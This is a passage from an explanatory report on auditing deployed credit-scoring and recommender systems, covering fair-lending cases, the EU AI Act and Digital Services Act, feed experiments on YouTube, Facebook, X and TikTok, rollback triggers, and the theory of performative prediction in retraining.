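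The settlement came almost eight years after Earnest stopped using the college default rate, far too late for the people the rate had affected. The state based part of its case on the federal credit discrimination law, and the federal changes of 2026 may make a similar case harder to bring on those grounds.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make monitoring after launch a general duty. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers of these high-risk systems must manage risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. They must also collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, and report serious incidents to the authorities, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

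Lenders that use a credit-scoring system must also assess, before first using it, how it might affect people's fundamental rights and which groups it might harm. They then have to monitor it, have competent staff oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are using it. A refused applicant can ask what part the system played in the decision. A lender that builds its own model has the duties of both builder and user, though banks can meet some of them through the internal controls that financial law already requires.

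The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to credit scoring. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's trade body, reports that the rules will now apply to stand-alone systems, including credit scoring, from 2 December 2027. For AI built into other products, the date is 2 August 2028. Banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

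A model already in use on the starting date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, so a lender that leaves an old scorecard alone could stay outside the rules for years. The Act also sets no limit on gaps in approval rates and does not explicitly require lenders to adopt a fairer model that works about as well. The amendments do make testing easier in one respect, because they extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). European auditors need this legal basis because the surname-and-address method depends on US census tables that have no equivalent in many European countries.

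### What the audits miss

An approval rate leaves out people who never applied. Suppose a lender advertises to 500 of every 1,000 adults in group A and 100 of every 1,000 in group B, choosing those most likely to qualify. Everyone who sees the advertisement applies, and the lender approves 60% in both groups. The ratio of the approval rates is 1.0, but group A gets 300 loans per 1,000 adults and group B gets 60. Relman Colfax warns lenders not to be reassured by equal approval rates if their marketing has already screened people out. An auditor can check for this screening by comparing the applicants with the adult population of the area, or with credit-agency records of people who borrowed elsewhere.

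Hardship after approval is harder to find. Payment records show who defaulted, but not who kept up by running down savings or borrowing from relatives. Some of the damage may have nothing to do with the model. New York's inquiry into the Apple Card dealt with who got credit and on what terms. The CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* describes a later federal case in which the agency found that the bank had misled cardholders about payment plans for Apple devices and about how it would apply refunds. The agency ordered the bank to pay $19.8 million to customers and a $45 million penalty. An audit of approvals would not have found either problem.

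An auditor cannot see the combined effect of several lenders in any one lender's records. Suppose five lenders each approve 50% of group A and 45% of group B, a ratio of 0.90. If their decisions are independent, all five refuse about 3% of group A and 5% of group B. If they use the same score and threshold, they all refuse the same 50% of group A and 55% of group B. Each lender's audit gives the same result in both cases. Even the Upstart monitor, which examined a model that several banks share, did not follow refused applicants to see whether they found a loan elsewhere. A regulator with access to credit-agency records could count the people who apply to several lenders and are refused by all of them.

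Audits also face the selective-labels problem, since lenders observe repayment only on the loans they made. As the Upstart monitor points out, an earlier model's wrongful refusals don't count against either the existing model or the alternatives. Test loans to refused applicants would help, but none of the three cases involved any.

### Lenders' objections

Lenders object first to the cost. An audit like Upstart's needs lawyers, statisticians and machine-learning specialists, and the monitor says protecting the company's secrets made the testing much slower and more laborious than an internal review. For a lender that makes a few hundred loans a year, such an audit would be disproportionate, and the samples would be too small to reveal much. The argument is weaker for large lenders, which already keep most of the data and retest their models for accuracy.

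Lenders also have reason to keep their models confidential, because a published model is easier for competitors to copy and for applicants to game. But the public Upstart reports say only that the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, so a reader can't tell whether it was 0.89 or 0.60. Publishing the ratio would reveal very little about how the model works. For the underlying data, Relman Colfax suggests secure facilities where approved researchers could work with confidential records. The CFPB once considered such a programme for mortgage data but did not adopt it.

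The most serious objection concerns legal exposure. A lender that finds a gap, identifies a fairer model and decides against it has created a record that a future plaintiff could use as evidence. Regulation B protects some self-tests from disclosure, such as those using mock applicants, but not statistical analysis of existing loan files. Settling with one authority does not end the risk either, since the Earnest agreement leaves other agencies and private plaintiffs free to sue. Under the federal position of 2026, a lender might also worry that choosing a model by its racial outcomes could itself look like discrimination.

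Lenders can reduce the risk by deciding in advance how much accuracy they would give up and by recording why they rejected each alternative. Regulators could help by saying which methods they accept, as Relman Colfax and all the parties to the Upstart agreement recommended. Not testing is also risky, at least under state law. Massachusetts alleged, among other things, that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact.

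## Auditing a recommender in use

A lending auditor can start from a file of applications, decisions and repayments. Outsiders can rarely get equivalent records for a recommender's feed, which also has no single outcome like repayment. An auditor of the feed also has to separate the effect of the ranking from the user's own taste, since somebody who sees 300 dieting videos in a week may have searched for most of them. This requires a comparison with what similar people see, do or believe under a different ranking.

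### Five ways to audit a feed

| Method | What it can establish | Access and cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | How the feed responds to a given pattern of behaviour | No help from the platform; fairly cheap | The script may not resemble any real user |
| Donated data | What real users saw and did | Users' consent; moderate cost, mostly payments | Donors differ from other users, and there is no comparison feed |
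| Randomized changes | The effect of a ranking on the people who get it | The platform's help, a feed setting or a browser extension; expensive | Users affect each other, and some drop out |
| Long-running holdout group | Effects that build up over months or years | Only the platform can run one; cheap for the platform | Users affect each other, and unhappy ones leave |
| Internal records | What the company measured, knew and decided | Legal powers, a leak or the company's consent; slow | The company may never have measured the harm |

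An auditor can test a recommender with scripted accounts, or bots, which are operated by a program. Suppose two new bots watch the same 200 videos, but one lingers on every dieting video. If dieting videos then make up 40% of that bot's feed and 3% of the other's, the auditor has shown that the feed responds strongly to lingering. The auditor can't tell from this test how many people end up with such a feed, because few real users behave so consistently. The test also can't show how the videos affect viewers, because bots have no moods or opinions.

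Users can donate data by handing over their viewing history or installing a browser extension that copies the posts they see, but few agree to do so. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, offered extra pay for running an extension, but only 599 of the 4,965 people who finished their experiment ran it at the end. A harm that affects 1% of users would appear in about six of 599 files. Donors may also differ from other users. If 5% of users are stuck in a harmful run of videos, and they are half as likely as other users to donate, the auditor will find such runs in only 2.6% of the files.

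Random assignment solves the problem of taste because it gives both groups the same mix of tastes on average. Outsiders can run this kind of experiment without the platform's help if the app lets users choose between feeds, or if participants install an extension that reorders their posts. Dropouts make these experiments expensive, because researchers must recruit more people than they end up studying. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) ended up with a sample of 9,386 from the 17,095 people who installed its reranking extension.

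An auditor using a long-running holdout group has to follow everyone the platform originally assigned to either group, including those who leave. If a new ranking makes 10% of users miserable and they all delete the app, the remaining users would appear as content in a survey as the holdout group.

A holdout can also keep people on a rule that the company already suspects is harmful. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review of the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent such repetition. The case doesn't show whether the changes would have helped him, but the group was probably much larger than the test required. With about 11,000 people in each group,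 a test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% in the share of users who get such streams.

Internal records may be the richest evidence, because they include the results of the company's own tests. Outsiders learned from leaked documents that Facebook staff had linked its 2018 ranking weights to angrier posts. But a leaker chooses which documents to release, and a company that never surveyed its users about a problem will have no record of it.

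### YouTube: bots with real viewing histories

Early critics of YouTube argued that its recommendations draw viewers towards political extremes. Auditors who sent bots or people to follow the recommendations found a political slant in them. Researchers who studied real viewing records found that people did not, on average, watch more radical videos over time, and that their choices closely matched what they read on other sites. These results don't settle whether the recommender draws viewers towards extremes. Someone who follows every recommendation may see slanted videos, but fewer than they would have chosen themselves. Viewing records leave out the recommendations that users ignored.

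Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 125 sequences of 120 videos each from records of what a panel of 87,988 US desktop users watched between October 2021 and December 2022. Thirty-two sequences came from people with centrist viewing habits and 93 from a group whose news viewing was mostly far-right.

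For each sequence, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. The first bot then watched the remaining 60 videos the real person had watched. The second always took the top "up next" suggestion, the third picked at random from 30 suggestions in the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from 15 on the homepage. The study measured how far the person's own choices departed from the recommendations by comparing the first bot's viewing with the others'.

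On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the real person. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The recommendations did not become steadily more extreme as the bots kept watching.

A further experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when someone's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right suggestions had nearly vanished from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. Bots that had first watched 120 far-right videos took longer to lose such suggestions on the homepage, but not in the sidebar.

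This is good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 was not pushing typical viewers to the far right. It is much weaker evidence about YouTube's effect on a viewer over several years, because the real person's choices already reflect past recommendations. Suppose a viewer starts at 2 on a 10-point scale of partisanship, and three years of recommendations raise this to 6. If the recommendations now average 5, the bot experiment will show YouTube moderating this viewer by one point, even though YouTube caused the whole four-point rise.

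The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, scored channels instead of individual videos, and had no data from phones. Their results don't apply to YouTube before 2019, when it changed its algorithm to reduce the viewing of borderline content. The group with the heaviest far-right viewing had only 17 histories. Even so, the work needed more than 150 Google accounts and about 811,000 minutes (563 days) of viewing. That is a lot for a university team, but the method requires no permission from YouTube.

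### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta worked with outside academics on a set of experiments during the 2020 US election. The agreement let Meta reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and barred it from censoring the findings, according to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a paper from the project, reports that Meta also paid for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection. The project's independent observer, quoted in Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), considered the studies rigorous but thought that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

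*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one of these experiments. From 24 September to 23 December, randomly chosen users got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while others kept the normal ranking. The sample included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public-affairs school at Guess's university.

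People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources and about half as much uncivil content. But after three months the groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, in how far apart they were on the issues, or in affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

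The chronological feed is an odd comparison for judging the algorithm's harm. An expert in Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that it does not limit accounts that post constantly. Participants also moved some of their time to TikTok and YouTube, which have their own recommenders. The experiment therefore compared two flawed feeds on two platforms and did not test how people fare without engagement ranking.

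Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, raised a more serious problem. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking, intended to show people less news from untrustworthy sources. These changes altered the comparison group's feed, but Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during the period of the changes. Readers of the Guess paper might therefore think that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation better than it does.

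In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 41% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The period that Bagchi and colleagues examined began on 3 November, so it covered about 50 of the experiment's 90 days. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, then without the changes the algorithmic feed's share would still have been about 32% lower than the chronological feed's. This estimate is rough, and the real difference could be smaller, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of false election stories may have hidden part of the changes' effect.

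Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that another ranking system might have given different results. Meta responded to the criticism by saying it had been open with the researchers about its actions, and both Meta and its research partners said Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions. *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, a news story reposted on Slashdot, also reports that no correction was warranted. That seems right, since the measurements are not in dispute. But the reply about the conclusions doesn't address the problem, which is that Meta controlled the feed the researchers used as their baseline. Bagchi and colleagues note that a platform that knows it is under study could temporarily improve its algorithm. They suggest that platforms disclose major ranking changes. The dates and exact effects of most of the 63 changes are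 still not public.

### X: switching the algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could randomly assign active US users to one of the two and pay them to stay on it. The experiment lasted about seven weeks, and roughly 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed all or most of the time.

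Before the experiment, about three-quarters of participants used the algorithmic feed and the rest used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both starting and stopping use of the algorithm. The table gives these effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
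| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conservative share of accounts followed | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |

If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations moves a person in the middle to about the 55th percentile. On single questions, people who had switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

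The algorithm gave users somewhat more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. Some users then began following conservative activists. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not switched, though this finding comes from the small group that ran the extension. It would explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, because people who leave the algorithm keep following the accounts it led them to.

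The explanation is plausible but not certain. The people who gained the algorithm had earlier chosen to avoid it, while those who lost it had mostly accepted the default. Adjusting for differences such as age and education did not remove the asymmetry, but people who avoid an algorithm may react to it differently. The switch-off experiment had 3,759 participants and the switch-on experiment had 1,206, so a lack of participants does not explain why switching off showed no effect.

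### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than they appear to. On X, Facebook and Instagram, switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Neither team found an effect on affective polarization, which people form over many years. On X, opinions about events in the news that summer did change among people new to the algorithm, a group the Meta experiment did not include.

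The YouTube bots measured what a person watches, so they could not have detected a change of opinion. A viewer can become more hostile while watching the same mix of videos.

Platforms also differ in their content and their owners' aims. Politics made up a much larger share of X than of Instagram. X's owner can change its ranking at will, and the experiment there took place after Elon Musk bought the company but a year before he endorsed Trump. Findings about Facebook in November 2020 partly reflect 63 temporary changes. None of the three systems still exists in the form that researchers tested, so an auditor in 2026 would need to test again.

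### What a null result leaves open

Experiments on individuals are limited in the same way as small A/B tests, because everyone outside the test carries on as before. Suppose engagement ranking has raised political hostility in a country by 10 points. One point comes from each person's own feed, and nine come from politicians and newspapers that have become angrier because anger ranks well. Moving 10,000 people to a chronological feed will lower their hostility by one point at most, because they still have the same politicians and newspapers. If the experiment can't detect a one-point change, its result will be null even though ranking raised hostility by 10 points.

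Guess and colleagues recognised part of this problem. According to Iyer, they noted that people on the chronological feed still saw posts from friends who were themselves on the algorithmic feed, and that three months may have been too short. Stray and colleagues likewise expect reranking a whole platform to have a larger effect than their extension did, partly because creators would respond.

Effects too small to detect in an experiment can also matter in a large population. With two groups of 10,000 people, the standard error of the difference between them is

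$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{10{,}000}+\frac{1}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.014$$

standard deviations. An experiment of this size would miss a true effect of 0.02 about 70% of the time. If opinions on some issue follow a bell curve and the public is evenly split, a shift of 0.02 moves 0.8% of people to the other side. Among 100 million voters that is 800,000 people, which can decide a close election.

None of this is evidence that a society-wide effect exists. The effect could be zero, or the ranking could reduce hostility by hiding uncivil posts, as it may on some platforms. Only a comparison of whole regions or countries could measure it. A null result for individuals is still useful, because it rules out the claim that changing someone's feed for three months will transform their politics.

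### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the company to investigate first. Its strictest rules apply to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must repeat the investigation every year.

Article 34 requires the platform to assess the systemic risks from its service at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They include harm to elections and public debate, fundamental rights, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The platform must consider how its recommender contributes to each. Because the duty concerns risks rather than single posts, it can cover an emergent harm that no content rule would catch.

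Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. For a recommender, that can mean testing and changing the ranking. The Act gives no figure for how much remaining harm makes a measure ineffective, just as fair-lending law gives none for how much accuracy a lender can lose.

Article 37 also requires an independent audit every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but must give it access to data and premises. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the auditor also makes recommendations, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain what it will do instead. The company must publish the assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report, though it can remove confidential information.

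Article 40 lets regulators demand data and explanations of how a recommender works. Approved researchers can also request internal data through a national regulator to study systemic risks. They need to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to keep the data safe. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Researchers can ask for the results of a holdout experiment that a platform has already run, but they can't make it start one.

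Access to data matters because platforms have been voluntarily sharing less of it. Bagchi and colleagues note that X and Reddit have become less transparent, and that Facebook had not updated the dataset behind their analysis since 2022.

### What the published audits are worth

Companies published the first audits in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms carried out most of them, and several companies got negative opinions on particular duties. Such firms are good at checking whether a company has a procedure and follows it, which suits a duty like offering a complaints form. Such checks work less well for a recommender, because the feed can do harm even when the company follows its procedure perfectly.

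TikTok's risk assessment for 2025 illustrates how little information an auditor may have. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined how the company dealt with what it calls "Concentrated Content", meaning repeated videos on one theme that may harm viewers even if each video follows the rules. TikTok acknowledged the risk but rated it only as part of a broad category that also includes overuse and social comparison. It rated the category's severity medium-high, its probability likely, and the risk remaining after countermeasures medium.

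For that last rating, TikTok relied on figures for the videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main countermeasure, which it calls dispersion, spaces out similar videos that do *not* break the rules. The number of removals therefore does not show whether a teenager still gets a fifth video in a row on the same theme. TikTok does not specify in the report how much repetition it tolerates, and it measures its tools for users by how many people adopt them instead of by whether they work.

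A useful report would give figures that an auditor could verify. For example, it might state that 2% of users under 18 got more than 100 videos about dieting in a week, and that this fell to 1.5% among a random group with dispersion. The public could then debate whether 1.5% is acceptable. If the report gave only a rating of "medium", an auditor could confirm only that the company had chosen that rating.

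The system's best feature is probably that a regulator with legal powers can go beyond the audit report and investigate the platform, as the European Commission has now done with TikTok.

### The TikTok findings

In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok under the Act. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) summarises the set issued on 24 July, which concerns the safety of minors' accounts. The other two sets concern the feed.

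In its preliminary findings of 6 February, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission names four addictive features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It says that TikTok did not adequately assess how these could harm users and disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also says that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls demanded time and skill from parents.

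The Commission drew on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, and replies to the Commission, as well as published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll and other addictive features over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

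The findings of 6 November concern the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, particularly for minors and vulnerable adults. The Commission believes TikTok neither properly assessed this risk nor reduced it.

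According to Martin, investigators chose to focus on videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day". Officials accepted that each video can look harmless on its own, but argued that repetition causes the damage. This makes the case a clear example of alleged emergent harm. The officials said it was the first time the EU had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

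The investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. One official said they did not need the exact algorithm, which is plausible because auditors can use scripted accounts to test whether a button works without reading the code.

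The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. That is a sound reason, but it means outside researchers can't repeat the tests, and an obvious question is how closely the test accounts resembled real teenagers. TikTok does have the right to examine the evidence. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the feed made particular users ill, which would be far harder than showing that it repeats certain videos. The Commission alleges that TikTok did not properly assess and reduce a risk, and Martin reports that the company had identified some of the problems in its own assessments.

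Officials want TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, not on signals such as how long they watch. They said that other platforms also create rabbit holes and that the Commission was looking beyond TikTok. TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

Both sets of findings about the feed were still preliminary in early November 2026. TikTok can reply to them before the Commission decides, and Stokel-Walker notes that this has taken a year or more in earlier cases. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

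## Changing a system after it has been deployed

A lender or platform whose audit finds a problem can retrain the model, move a threshold, change the target, add a constraint or withdraw the system. Retraining is the easiest because it needs no new decision about what the system is for, but this also means it can't fix a system that has the wrong target.

### Which finding calls for which change

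| Audit finding | Change | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions no longer match outcomes | Retrain on newer data | The modelling team, with an independent check |
| Predictions are right, but the rule approves too many or too few people | Move the threshold | The lender's credit committee |
| The system does well on its target while borrowers or users do worse | Change the target | Senior management, after hearing from the people affected |
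| One particular harm remains under any sensible target | Add a constraint, such as a limit on repeated videos | Management and compliance staff |
| Serious harm continues and nobody can quickly explain or reduce it | Withdraw the system | A named person who needs no commercial approval |

A badly chosen target can easily be mistaken for a bad prediction. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study which found that X's feed favours posts that conflict with users' values. The researchers suggest that this may happen because people reply to posts they dislike. If so, X's model may be predicting replies correctly, and retraining would only make it better at finding disliked posts that people will reply to. X would instead have to change the target so that angry replies no longer count as successes.

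A lender whose "90%" applicants now repay at 84% has the opposite problem. Its target may be fine, and it needs newer data.

When a company withdraws a system, whatever it uses instead can also do harm. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content than the normal ranking did. Companies should therefore test a fallback before they need it.

People whose job is to raise a metric shouldn't have the last word on changing it. Facebook, for example, judged fixes to its 2018 engagement metric partly by their effect on that same metric. In lending, moving a threshold because defaults have become more expensive is an ordinary business decision. But a modelling team has no special authority to decide how much profit to give up for borrowers' long-term finances, because that decision divides money between the lender and its customers.

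### Triggers and rollback

Before making a change, the company should write down what it will measure, what result would make it reverse the change, who will act on that result, and which version they will restore. Otherwise, the change's supporters can keep delaying a reversal by asking for more data.

Suppose the invented lender from earlier sections, which breaks even at a repayment probability of 83%, lowers its threshold to 80%. It plans to make 400 extra loans and expects 81.5% of the borrowers to repay, which would lose it 44 units. It decides in advance to restore the old threshold if fewer than 78% repay. If its prediction is right, it has about a 3% chance of reversing the change by mistake. If the true repayment rate is 75%, it has about a 90% chance of reversing the change. Since repayment takes years, the lender also needs an earlier warning sign, such as the share of borrowers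 who are 30 days late after six months.

The threshold for making a change should be some distance from the threshold for reversing it. If a platform limits dieting videos when 2% of teenagers get long runs of them and lifts the limit at 1.9%, random variation alone could make the platform turn the limit on and off every few weeks.

Rolling back to the old model after a trial does not undo the trial's effects on people. Borrowers who defaulted during the trial keep their damaged credit records. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, people who left the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had found through it. The old model may also change if engineers retrain it on data from the trial. A company should therefore save the old model with its weights and training data, and try each change on a small random group first.

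### Why retraining may not settle

Companies usually retrain when the data drift away from a model's predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the case in which the model itself causes the drift. Each new model changes people's behaviour, so the model has to be retrained again on the new data. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

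Watch time is a simple example, which Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, also uses. A platform gives more prominent places to videos that it expects people to watch for longer, and the prominence itself adds viewing time. Suppose a video gets 10 seconds on its own merits, plus half a second for every second predicted. After each retraining, the new prediction is

$$x_{t+1}=10+0.5\,x_t.$$

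Each new prediction is 10 plus half the previous one. Starting from 0, the prediction goes to 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, halving its distance from 20 each time. It settles at 20, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20.

If each predicted second instead adds 1.2 seconds of viewing, the prediction goes from 0 to 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and each increase is 1.2 times the previous one. The prediction never settles, although in practice the length of the video would eventually stop the growth.

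Even with a factor below 1, convergence can be too slow to be useful. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as the factor approaches 1. With a factor of 0.5, the prediction gets within 1% of its final value after 7 retrainings. With a factor of 0.9, it takes 44 retrainings, or 44 years for a lender that retrains once a year.

For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

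$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The constant $\gamma$ measures how sharply the training error curves upwards around its lowest point, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the data or parameters change. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. With squared error in the watch-time example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is that $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

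The proof also assumes that the error has no flat stretches or sudden bends. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that if any of these conditions fails, retraining may still settle but is not guaranteed to. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender whose applicants adjust parts of their files, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled when files were hard to change, but not when they were easy enough to change.

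Thresholds are a particular problem, because a tiny change in a prediction can completely change what happens to someone. As an extreme example, suppose a school helps every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%, and that pupils who get help always graduate while the others never do. If the model predicts 0% for every pupil, they all get help and graduate, so the retrained model predicts 100%. Nobody then gets help or graduates, and the next model predicts 0% again.

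If the school trained on all its past records instead of only the latest year's, its predictions would go 0%, 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43%, and settle at around 50%. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining settles in a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier models.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a company can reach stability however people respond, if it picks at random among the successive models from a suitable learning method. The method only has to do about as well over time as the best single model would have done on the same data. Random choice helps because a single stable model may not exist or may be computationally intractable to find. It would suit a recommendation feed but is much harder to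 defend in lending, where two people with identical files could get different answers on the same day.

Hardt suggests two other remedies. One is to add a penalty that shrinks every prediction. If the penalty divides each new prediction by 1.5, the prediction in the runaway example becomes $(10+1.2\,x_t)/1.5$ and settles at 33.3 seconds. This is too low, because the real watch time is then 50 seconds. But if every video has the same feedback factor, the videos are still ranked in order of merit.

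The other remedy is to measure the feedback directly. In the runaway example, the first retraining raised the prediction by 10 and the second by 12, and 12/10 gives the factor of 1.2. A platform could pause automatic retraining whenever this ratio rises above, say, 0.8. The calculation assumes that nothing else changed between the two retrainings, so a holiday or an election could make the ratio misleading.

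### Stable models that do harm

At the school, the predicted chance of graduating settles at around 50%, and about half the pupils fail. If the school kept the model that predicted 0% for everyone, all the pupils would graduate, so its predictions would all be wrong.

Retraining a feed until its predictions are stable can also leave it in the wrong order. Suppose video A gets 10 seconds on its merits and has a feedback factor of 0.5, while video B gets 12 seconds and has a factor of 0.2. The predictions settle at 20 seconds for A and 15 for B. Both are correct, but the weaker video ranks first because it gains more from prominence. Hardt argues that retraining eventually finds an item's quality even if 90% of a click is due to its position. That conclusion assumes position helps every item about equally, and his equations for unequal effects allow the order to change.

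Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest error on the data it produces. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) applies one of their examples to lending. Suppose that 60% of stronger applicants and 40% of weaker ones would repay if the model had no influence, and that predictions are partly self-fulfilling. If the strength of this effect, $\varepsilon$, is 0.2, the two models compare as follows.

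| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger applicants: predicted repayment | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Stronger applicants: actual repayment | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Weaker applicants: predicted repayment | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| Weaker applicants: actual repayment | 37.5% | 36.7% |
| Average squared error | 0.2344 | 0.2333 |

The optimal model has a lower error than the stable model because it pushes the two groups apart, which makes them easier to predict. Weaker applicants repay less often under the stable model than they would if the model had no influence, and less often still under the optimal model. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, so neither model is a good guide to what helps borrowers.

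Stable and optimal models are close together when people respond only weakly to the model, but they can be very different when the response is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the only stable model can be the one with the highest error, even when retraining is certain to converge. A company that sees its model stop changing therefore learns very little about whether the model is good.

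### Constraining a credit model by its long-term effects

A lender that finds borrowers worse off two years later needs a rule that takes those two years into account. Most research on the delayed impact of loans assumes that it knows how a decision changes someone's finances. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, estimate the effect from past records instead. Their algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), looks for an accurate model that meets the constraint

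$$\Pr\bigl(\mathbb{E}[I\mid \text{group}]\ge\tau\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

$I$ is the later outcome under the new model, such as an applicant's savings rate two years after the decision. $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable average of $I$ for the group, such as the group's average under the old model. $\delta$ is the accepted risk of being wrong.

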